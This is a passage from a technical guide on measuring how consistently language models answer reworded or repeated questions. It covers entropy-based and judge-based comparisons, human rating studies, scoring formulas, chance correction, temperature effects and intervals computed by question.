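Here $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. The result is 0 if all answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread across groups, so a high value means low consistency.

The four bridge answers form one group of three and one group of one. The entropy is $-(0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25)$, or 0.81 bits. If the entailment model fails to match the bare "1932" with the other two correct answers, there are three groups and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four answers.

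Entropy can rank models differently from the share of matching pairs. Suppose one model's ten answers split evenly between two meanings, while another model gives one answer seven times and three others once each. The second model has more matching pairs (47% against 44%) but also higher entropy (1.36 bits against 1), so it looks less consistent by that measure.

The grouping rule and the order of the answers can affect the result here, as they can for cosine clusters. Suppose answer P matches Q and Q matches R, but P does not match R. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts all linked answers in one group, so the entropy is 0. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, so the entropy is 0 if Q comes first but 0.92 bits if P does.

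Small samples cause another problem, because they can miss rarer meanings and make the entropy too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a solution from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If $n$ answers have $k$ meanings, and $f$ of those meanings occur once, the estimated total is:

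$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n-f}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The estimate is $4 \times 10 / 8$, or five meanings, one of them unseen. Because the formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, the researchers combined it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They then multiplied each share by $c = k/\hat{S}$, to leave room for unseen meanings, and calculated:

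$$H_c = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{c p_i \log_2 (c p_i)}{1-(1-c p_i)^n}$$

The denominator gives more weight to meanings that a sample of $n$ answers could easily have missed. With $c = 0.8$, the entropy in the example rises from 1.69 to 2.09 bits.

McCabe and colleagues tested this on five models and four sets of questions, treating the entropy of 100 answers as the true value. With ten answers, the correction reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The correction does not fix bad grouping, though. An entailment model that splits equivalent answers into separate groups makes the entropy too high, which can hide the effect of a small sample.

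Hoche and colleagues improved the comparison instead. They trained an encoder, which receives the question with each answer, to place correct answers to the same question closer together and incorrect answers farther from correct ones. Using this encoder improved existing methods for detecting wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for requests like "Name a continent". The tests also measured how well the scores predicted errors, so a tester who wants to know whether two answers agree needs a different check.

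McCabe and colleagues did such a check on 131 questions with several possible answers. One person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers by meaning, and the researchers calculated how often each method agreed with that person about a pair:

| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers that all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, two-way | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two-way | 84% | 80% |
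| Embeddings, linked at a cosine of 0.95 | 82% | 77% |

In the last column every pair should match, so the entailment model wrongly split 11% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini 20%.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing even when they share no words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which were equivalent as answers to the same question.

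The prompt can take several forms. McCabe and colleagues gave the judge the question and both answers, asked whether one answer entailed the other, and allowed only the replies "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Raj and colleagues asked more directly, "Are both of the answers same?" Their prompt first gave the judge six example pairs of answers, including 125 mph and 165 mph for the speed of a falling penny. Such examples can show a judge how large a difference must be to matter. For the bridge, a tester could ask whether both answers give the same opening year.

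Model judges often reject answers that people accept. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases, it rejected an answer that people had accepted, often because the answer lacked detail, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they had rejected. It therefore rejected 15% of the answers people accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. If a judge made errors at these rates when comparing pairs, a model whose answers really agreed in 90% of pairs would score about 77%.

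Using a second judge may not help much. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested model judges on answers to riddles from different cultures and found that the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They rejected about 5% of answers that people had labeled simply correct, but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Rejecting a valid answer is a serious error in an accuracy test but could be right in a consistency test, since two valid solutions to a riddle are still different answers. A judge's record in one kind of test therefore does not carry over to the other.

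*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) is closer to a consistency test. Two experts scored 100 lists of five answers on how the answers grouped by meaning, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judges' scores matched theirs exactly for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. This level of agreement may be good enough for an average over many questions, but the scores are less reliable for picking out individual questions with inconsistent answers.

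The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a method in which the judge scores the texts twice, in a different order each time, and the two scores are averaged. Testers should also report how often the two verdicts differ, because an average of 0.5 can come from two moderate scores or from a 0 and a 1.

### What 2,976 people thought

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues) compared automatic indicators with the judgments of ordinary users. Half of its 100 prompts were questions about short stories from CoQA, and half were real chatbot requests from LMSYS, from which the researchers removed coding questions and other unsuitable prompts.

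They assigned each prompt to one of three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B), which answered it ten times. The prompts were not reworded, so the study covers only differences between repeated answers. Each of the 2,976 participants rated five pairs of answers, for a total of 14,880 ratings. They used this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely dissimilar |
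| 1 | Same topic, but not equivalent |
| 2 | Some shared details, but not equivalent |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences |
| 5 | Completely equivalent |

The scale measures similarity, which is not quite the same as agreement. The instructions illustrated a score of 2 with two conflicting statements, one about birds flying "out of the nest" and the other about birds flying "into the nest". By the same standard, "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923" might get a 2 or a 3.

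At least five people rated each pair. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest, so ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 give 4.33. This average was the pair's consistency score. An answer's score was its average similarity to the other nine answers, and a prompt's score was the average of its ten answers' scores.

The researchers compared pairs using four indicators. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, and Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) embeds whole texts. At the level of answers, the researchers added semantic entropy, which is based on an entailment model. They compared the indicators with people's judgments using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if an indicator ranks the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

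USE did best overall, with a correlation of 0.75 for pairs of answers, although BERTScore did better for pairs from Mistral. At the level of answers, the best correlation was 0.80, and semantic entropy did worse than USE. USE also came closest to people's ratings of whole prompts. The indicators matched people's ratings better on CoQA than on LMSYS at all three levels.

Some individual prompts show large gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1:

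| Prompt | People | USE |
|---|---|---|
| Write a recipe for a unique dessert | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Write something about introversion and a small circle of friends (shortened) | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| What has Williams become with this win? | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The recipes were probably for different desserts but had similar layouts and vocabulary, which can raise an embedding score.

The researchers also combined 16 measures of the model's confidence in each token it generated. The combined measure matched people's ratings about as well as USE did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.81. It needs only one answer, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities and human ratings to train on.

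Even a correlation of 1 would not justify a cutoff. If people rate three pairs 5, 3 and 1, and an indicator gives them 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, the correlation is 1, but all three pairs pass a cutoff of 0.95.

The study did not test exact match, the Jaccard index, newer encoders or model judges, so its results do not show whether those indicators agree with human judgments better or worse than USE does. Testers who use them need their own human labels for comparison.

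Raj and colleagues tested some other indicators on answers to reworded questions. Three volunteers labeled pairs of answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions as consistent or inconsistent. These are the correlations with their labels:

| Indicator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, with a model judge | 0.83 |
| Entailment model | 0.73 |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.26 |
| Overlap of names | 0.14 |

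Semantic entropy ranked first here but did worse than USE in the larger study. The two studies used different versions of it. Raj's team had a language model shorten each answer to a few words and then judge whether the short answers were the same. The volunteers also gave yes-or-no labels instead of ratings. A result for "semantic entropy" therefore applies only to the version tested.

Omer Akgul, who worked on the larger study, recommends in *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)* that companies periodically check their indicators against people's judgments, especially in new fields and after major model updates.

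### How judges respond to small changes

Human labels show how often an indicator is wrong. A tester can find out what affects the indicator by planting a known change in a text. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026). They later revised the study, first released in April 2026, with newer models.

They changed one sentence in each passage by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date. The changed sentence had up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Seven models then scored the similarity of the original and altered passages from 0 to 100.

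All seven judges gave the lowest scores to negation and the highest to swaps of "and" and "or", but they used the scale very differently. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the passage had 15 to 19 sentences and one was negated, Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high, so whether a pair passes a cutoff of 90 can depend on the judge.

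Scores depended on more than the change itself:

- **Length:** Every judge gave higher average scores to longer passages, in which the altered sentence made up a smaller part.
- **Position:** GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5 or 6 points lower when the change came early. For the other judges, position made little difference.
- **Surroundings:** Unrelated sentences around the change raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and type of change. This may be because the altered sentence no longer conflicted with its neighbors.
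- **Chance:** When judges scored the same single-sentence pair twice, they gave the same score only 19–70% of the time, depending on the judge.

The scores also depended on the instructions. The main prompt described four bands of scores, with high scores for texts on the same subject. Gemma 4 gave negated passages an average of 81 with this prompt, 91 without the bands, and 64 with a scale much like the one in the user study. Even with that scale, it rated 75% of the passages with swapped "and" and "or" as completely equivalent to the originals.

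Aksoy's team did not test whether the scores were correct. They always negated a sentence by adding "not", so they also could not tell whether the judges were responding to the reversed meaning or only to the word.

### The self-comparison test

Aksoy and colleagues also tried to make scoring more objective. They had Gemma 4 list the facts in each passage as triples of subject, relation and object. A program then compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, counting only exact matches.

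Each method was checked by comparing passages with themselves. With the ordinary prompts, more than 99% of these comparisons scored 100. With the triples, the average score was 58, and more than a third of the scores were below 50.

This happened because Gemma 4 often listed different facts when it processed the same text again. One sentence described the christening of a half-built ship called Stork. In one pass, the subject of the triple with the date was "the half-built sloop", and in the other it was "Stork". The sentence scored 33 against itself, which is the score for two lists of two triples if they share one. Longer passages scored lower because they had more facts to differ on. An altered passage outscored an identical one of the same length about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the changes had no effect.

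Every indicator should pass this self-comparison test: when both answers are the same text, it should return its highest score. Some of the indicators described so far can fail:

| Indicator | Result for two identical answers |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Passes |
| Exact match, with a random option for unreadable replies | Can fail |
| Jaccard index | Passes, unless both sets are empty and the tester scores that as 0 |
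| Cosine similarity | Passes if the encoder always gives a text the same embedding |
| Two-way entailment or a model judge | Should pass, but the tester has to check |
| Jaccard index of facts listed by a language model | Can fail badly |

The tester has to run the whole process separately on each copy. If the program lists the facts once and reuses the list, the copies will match perfectly and the tester won't see the problem.

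An indicator that gives every pair the highest score also passes this test, so the tester should add pairs with a deliberate conflict, such as a changed year, and check that they score clearly lower than identical pairs.

Even people do not always rate identical answers as fully consistent. In a small trial for *Estimating LLM Consistency*, 17 of 20 participants rated identical answers 5, but the other three gave a 4, a 3 and a 0. This is one reason to have several people rate each pair of answers.

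### When people disagree

Measuring an indicator against human judgments may seem pointless if people disagree about whether two answers are the same. Aksoy and colleagues note that researchers have debated how to define similarity since at least the 1970s without reaching a consensus.

How much people disagree depends on the task. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

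$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 80% of pairs "same" and agree on 90% of all pairs. By chance they would agree on 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or 0.69.

In *Beyond Case Law*, two people who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents reached a kappa of 0.88. Raj's three volunteers reached 0.9 on a similar measure. For the riddles in *CulturalRiddles*, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 depending on the community. Lujo Bauer, who also worked on the large user study, co-wrote a study of privacy-sensitive scenarios. Its 94 participants agreed little with one another about how helpful answers were and how well they protected privacy, which are more subjective questions than whether two dates match. Five language models agreed closely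 with one another on the same task but poorly with the participants, so agreement among model judges does not show that they agree with people.

Much of the disagreement about sameness goes away once the tester says what the answers are for. Here is how the purpose can change the verdict on three pairs:

| Answers | Is the bridge over 50 years old? | Year for a timeline | Date for an anniversary |
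|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1932" and "In 1923" | same | different | different |
| "In 1932" and "On 4 May 1932" | same | same | different |
| "On 4 May 1932" and "On 5 May 1932" | same | same | different |

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests that two answers to a question could count as equivalent if a language model gives them the same score. This works if the score captures everything that matters for the purpose at hand. If the score only records whether an answer is right, two different wrong dates both score 0 and count as consistent.

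Akgul points out that variety can be an advantage in poems and brainstorming, so a user who asks for ten dessert recipes may want low similarity between them.

A tester who collects labels should write down when two answers count as the same, with examples of borderline cases, and show labelers the question along with both answers. At least two people should label each pair independently. The labels should distinguish answers that conflict from answers that differ only in detail, so that the tester can later apply a stricter or looser rule without having the pairs relabeled.

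People will still disagree about some pairs, which limits how well any indicator can appear to perform. If two careful people agree on 90% of pairs, an indicator that agrees with each of them on 88% is close to human performance. Model judges can help find the difficult pairs. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed more often about answers when the judges also disagreed, so a tester could send those answers to extra reviewers. People still need to review a random sample of the other pairs, because judges that share most of their errors will often agree on a wrong verdict.

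## Turning comparisons into one score and allowing for run-to-run variation

After an indicator has compared the answers, the tester combines the results into a score. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of indicator. Suppose a model answers a question and four rewordings of it with X, X, X, X and Z. For the bridge, X could be 1932 and Z 1923.

### Five scores from the same five answers

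| Formula | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all pairs | 6 of 10 pairs match | 0.60 | The chance that two wordings picked at random get the same answer |
| Share of the commonest answer | 4 of 5 answers | 0.80 | How often the model gives its usual answer |
| Full agreement | not all five match | 0 | Whether the answer stays the same under every wording |
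| Entropy | $-(0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2)$ | 0.72 bits | How widely the answers spread, where 0 means no spread |
| Agreement with the original | 3 of 4 rewordings, or 0 of 4 | 0.75 or 0 | How often a rewording keeps the original answer |

Agreement with the original is 0.75 if a rewording produced Z, but 0 if the original wording produced it. This formula suits a tester who cares about one particular wording, such as the text of a form that thousands of people use. If the original is only one wording among many, agreement over all pairs is better because it treats them all alike.

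With many answers, it is easier to count how often each one occurs than to list the pairs. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) do this in *Flip-Flop Consistency*:

$$P = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{V(V-1)}$$

Here $V$ is the number of wordings and $n_c$ is the number that produced answer $c$. The example gives $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0)/(5 \times 4)$, or 0.60.

The formulas can also disagree about a whole data set. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with each question worded five ways. Model 1 gives four matching answers and one different answer to every question. Model 2 gives five matching answers to each of 60 questions and five answers that all differ to each of the other 40.

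| Formula, averaged over questions | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of the commonest answer | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Full agreement | 0 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.93 bits |

Asking Model 1 each question in several wordings and taking the most common answer would nearly always give the same result. This method would not help with the 40 questions on which Model 2 has no usual answer. However, Model 2 is completely stable on all the other questions, while Model 1 is not completely stable on any question.

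Some of the scores also depend on the number of wordings. If a model has an 80% chance of answering X and a 20% chance of answering Z each time, independently, these are the expected scores:

| Wordings | All pairs | Commonest answer | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Only agreement over all pairs stays the same, so it is the safest of the three for comparing studies with different numbers of rewordings.

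The tester also has to decide how to combine scores across questions when some replies are missing. Suppose one question has five matching answers and another has only two usable answers, which differ. Averaging the two questions' scores, 1 and 0, gives 0.50. Pooling all the pairs of answers gives 10/11, or 0.91, because the first question supplies ten of the eleven pairs.

### The consistency rate in SCORE

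Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) use agreement over all pairs in *SCORE*, a testing framework from NVIDIA. They call this measure the consistency rate and average it over questions. Their printed formula counts every matching pair twice but divides by the number of distinct pairs, so it would give the answers X, X, X, X, Z an impossible score of 1.2. They explain that a rate of 70% means 70% of the pairs match, so they intend the ordinary share.

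Other researchers give similar names to different formulas. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines "output consistency" as full agreement, so the five answers score 0, compared with 0.60 in *SCORE*. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier work that treats "sensitivity" and "consistency" as separate metrics, so one is not necessarily the reverse of the other.

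Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine open models on MATH and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. They varied the prompt in ten ways, changed the order of the options, and repeated one prompt five times with some randomness in the choice of words. Here are results for two of the models when they repeated the same MMLU-Pro prompt:

| Model | Matching pairs | Questions with the same answer all five times |
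|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 83.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54.4% | 37.9% |

The smaller model's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points between the five runs, although almost half of its pairs of answers differed.

The framework also averages the results from all three tests into one overall rate for each model. This rate cannot show whether a model is sensitive to the prompt, the order of the options or chance.

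### Why a spread of accuracies misses some changes

Some testers calculate a model's accuracy under each wording and report how much it varies. As Nalbandyan and colleagues point out, accuracy does not change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B:

| Answers to three wordings | Accuracy under each | Standard deviation | Agreement over pairs |
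|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The model in the third row never repeats an answer, but its accuracy is the same on every run, as it would be for a model that is always right.

XParaCon, a metric that Choi (2025) proposed in *RoParQ*, has this weakness. Each question has three versions: the original, a rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a rewording by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each version with the options in eight different orders. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its three accuracies on question $i$, and there are $n$ questions, then:

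$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}\right)$$

If a model gets one version right in four of the eight orders and the other two versions right in all eight, its accuracies are 0.5, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.24, which by itself would give a score of 2.1. The score rises by one point each time the average standard deviation halves. There is no top score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

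Measuring the spread within each question prevents a gain on one question from canceling a loss on another. But a model that is wrong on every version of a question still gets a standard deviation of 0. On math questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 73.8% of the time and Mistral-7B only 34.4%, yet Llama's lower score (1.924, against 2.728 for Mistral) would make it the less consistent model.

The way Choi selected the questions also worked against Llama-3.1-8B. Choi included a question only if that model answered just one or two of its three versions correctly in all eight orders. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore sure to have uneven accuracies on the chosen questions, and no other model had this handicap. The two scores are weak evidence of which model is steadier on ordinary questions.

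### POSIX, an index based on probabilities

*POSIX* (2024) introduced an index that does not need an answer key. If a model is insensitive to wording, its answer to one wording should be about equally probable under another. The index compares each answer's probability under the wording that produced it with its probability under the other wordings, then averages the differences.

An index based on probabilities can detect a change before the answer itself changes. Suppose "1932" has a probability of 0.90 under one wording and 0.55 under another. A model that always gives its most probable answer will output "1932" both times, so all five formulas in the first table would show perfect consistency. The probability index would reflect the drop.

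In the original tests, larger models were not necessarily less sensitive, nor were models with extra training in following instructions. Adding even one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably. The method requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Agreement by chance

Two random choices among $n$ equally likely options agree $1/n$ of the time. There are $n$ ways to agree, each with a probability of $1/n^2$. A model that guesses will therefore score 0.50 on a yes-or-no test and 0.25 on a test with four options. To compare such tests, the tester can correct the agreement for chance as Mancoridis and Hitzig did with their pass rates, using $1/n$ as the chance rate. An agreement of 0.70 means something different in each test:

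| Number of options | Agreement by chance | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In *SCORE*, every model was more consistent on AGIEval, which has up to five options, than on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because MMLU-Pro has more options and partly because it is harder.

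Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers, estimates chance agreement from how often the model gives each answer. Two models with the same raw agreement can therefore get very different scores. For example, two models might each give matching answers in 90% of pairs on a yes-or-no test. If the first answers "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If the second answers "yes" 95% of the time, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05, even though "yes" may have been the right answer to nearly every question on its test.

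Hejabi and colleagues rejected kappa for this reason and reported raw agreement. But raw agreement can be high because a model gives the same answer to everything. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its answers to different prompts agreed 85% of the time, but its average F1 score was only about 11 out of 100, which suggests it mostly gave one label. Raw agreement is easier to interpret when the tester also reports how often the model gave each answer.

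Similarity scores have no simple formula for chance, so the tester has to measure a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to different prompts, which typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to beat, because answers to different prompts do not share a topic.

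One baseline consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt that use different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program separated the answers. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. A score of 0.7 from the same encoder may therefore mean only that both answers respond to the same prompt. The baseline is imperfect because all the answers came from language models and may share a style that raises their similarity.

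### Separating rewording from run-to-run variation

The answers X, X, X, X and Z do not show that rewording changed anything. They could come from either of these models:

| Model | Agreement within a wording | Agreement across wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers X 80% of the time and Z 20% of the time, whatever the wording | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Always answers X to four wordings and Z to the other | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

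With one answer per wording, a tester cannot tell these models apart. The tester can instead ask the identical question several times and check whether answers to different wordings agree less than answers to the same wording. The difference between the two levels of agreement is the effect of rewording.

It is best to repeat every wording, not only the original. Five answers to each of five wordings give 50 pairs of answers to the same wording and 250 pairs of answers to different wordings. If the tester repeats only the original, and the model's answers happen to vary most on that wording, rewording can appear to make the model more consistent. The repeats also need the same settings as the rest of the test, because extra randomness would hide part of the effect of rewording.

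The 0.04 drop mentioned earlier from *Artificial Hivemind* comes from such a comparison. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Answers to the same wording were therefore already 0.179 short of a perfect score of 1, and rewording added 0.040 to that gap. A tester who had only the second figure might blame rewording for the whole gap of 0.219.

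Whether a drop of 0.040 is small depends on the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same encoder, found that answers with different ideas score about 0.71. If that baseline applies here, answers to the same wording scored only 0.11 above it, and rewording removed more than a third of that margin. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of prompts and models.

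The repeat controls described earlier for Faghih's team and for *ConsistencyAI* work in the same way, but they help isolate inconsistency only if the rewordings keep the original meaning. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested six models on online discussions with five versions of the instructions, and then with the original instructions five times. Two of the five versions included a warning against intervening too much. Since this changes the task, a different judgment under those versions could be correct rather than inconsistent.

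The effect of the prompt can also depend on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variation in models' output among its sources:

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated answers from the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

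The prompt mattered more than three times as much as run-to-run variation for originality, but about an eighth as much for the number of ideas. A tester who counted the ideas in one answer per prompt could easily mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the prompt.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Testers often try to remove run-to-run variation by setting the temperature to zero. The temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

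Answers to repeated requests can vary under greedy decoding, and even on online services with settings that should make the output the same every time. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how much models' analyses of customer feedback change from run to run, cites several experiments from 2025 on this problem.

Rounding is one cause of run-to-run variation. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. Every later token then depends on that choice,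 so two runs can produce very different answers. A company may also update its model between runs.

Testers who control the whole system can get identical output from repeated runs. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* used fixed random seeds, and repeated runs produced the same results on the sample tested. Testers who use an online service cannot count on this, so they should repeat some questions even at temperature zero.

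### Calculating intervals by question

A consistency score computed from a sample of questions needs an interval that shows how much the score might change with a different sample. A common mistake is to treat every pair of answers as independent evidence. Five answers form ten pairs, but each answer belongs to four of them, so one unusual answer can make four pairs disagree.

In the earlier example, Model 2's 100 questions produced 1,000 pairs, of which 60% agreed. The ten pairs from each question either all agreed or all disagreed, so there were only 100 independent results. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or 0.049, and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1000}$, or 0.015, and an interval from 0.57 to 0.63.

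For real data, the tester can calculate one score per question and base the interval on how much those scores vary. Another method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep all the answers to each question together.
3. Calculate the overall score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

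To compare two models on the same questions, the tester should calculate the difference in their scores on each question, then find the interval for the average difference. The same method works for the effect of rewording. The comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* used more than 100,000 answers but only 30 prompts. If the effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval around 0.040 would run from about 0.02 to 0.06. Collecting more answers to the same 30 prompts would do little to narrow it.

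Schaeffer and colleagues took this approach when they tested whether different phrasings of a prompt produce more varied metaphors. They had 750 answers for each combination of topic and phrasing, or 54,000 in all, but based their intervals on the 12 topics.

Even an interval calculated by question leaves out uncertainty from the choice of prompts if every question uses the same set. In *SCORE*, one of the ten prompts sharply lowered every model's accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks. It told the model to reply with a single letter, which may have discouraged it from working through the question. Nalbandyan and colleagues left this prompt out of their further analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect.

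A single prompt like that can change a consistency score considerably. Ten prompts form 45 pairs, and each prompt belongs to nine of them. If answers to nine of the prompts agree with each other 80% of the time, and answers to the tenth never agree with them, including the tenth lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.64. The tester can check for this by leaving out one prompt at a time and recalculating the score. Drawing new questions would not reveal it, because they would use the same ten prompts.

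### What to report

Readers can interpret a consistency score, and other testers can reproduce it, only if the report states:

- how many questions there were, where they came from and how the tester selected them
- what the perturbations were, how many each question had, and how the tester checked them
- the expected relation between the answers
- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test, the temperature and any other settings
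- the indicator, including any extraction rules, encoder or judge instructions
- the cutoff, if there is one, and how often the comparison was wrong when people checked it
- how many replies were missing or unreadable, and what the tester did with them
- the formula for combining comparisons, and whether it averages questions or pools pairs
- the level of agreement expected by chance, or the similarity of answers that differ in content
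- agreement within wordings, agreement across wordings, and the difference between them
- an interval calculated by question

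## Judging what a high or low score says about correctness

If a model gives conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but consistent answers can be wrong too. A model that always answers "1923" when asked what year a bridge opened gets a perfect consistency score even if the bridge opened in 1932.

A score therefore limits how accurate a model can be, but not how inaccurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $a$, independently each time, and two of its answers match with probability $S$. Two right answers always match, and the model gives two right answers with probability $a^2$, so $a^2$ cannot be larger than $S$:

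$$a \leq \sqrt{S}$$

The same limit applies to averages over many questions. Accuracy is at most 70% if agreement is 0.49, and at most 90% if agreement is 0.81. If agreement is 1, accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

A low score does not show that a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered at least one wording of a question correctly, which suggests that they knew the fact but did not always retrieve it. However, a model that is guessing will also sometimes be right if the question is asked in enough wordings.

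### When both answers can be right

The limit on accuracy holds only if a question has a single right answer and the indicator recognizes it in any form. Many questions break one of these conditions:

- **Several right answers:** "Name a country that borders Switzerland" has five. A model that names a different one each time has an agreement of 0 and an accuracy of 100%.
- **Open questions:** Asked why a city built a bridge, a model might mention trade once and flood damage to the old bridge the next time. Both can be true.
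- **Differences of detail:** "1932" and "May 1932" can both be right, but a strict indicator counts them as different.
- **Ambiguity:** If people could walk across the bridge in 1931 and drive across it in 1932, both years are defensible.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by choosing the questions carefully. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) excludes "why" questions, questions with several answers, answers longer than five tokens, and facts that change over time. If a model gives conflicting answers to one of the remaining questions, that is good evidence of an error, but the same conclusion can't be drawn for the kinds of question that were excluded.

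### Adding a neutral sentence

Researchers can find out how often consistent answers are right only by measuring it. Siyang Wu, Yibo Jiang and Bryon Aragam did so in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026), using 16 main models and six benchmarks. They kept each question's wording and added a short sentence before it, on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, they introduced a question about a singer's EP with "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

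Each model answered every question 30 times without an added sentence and 30 times with one. For answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a letter, their score works out as:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \left(\frac{A + B}{2} - C\right)$$

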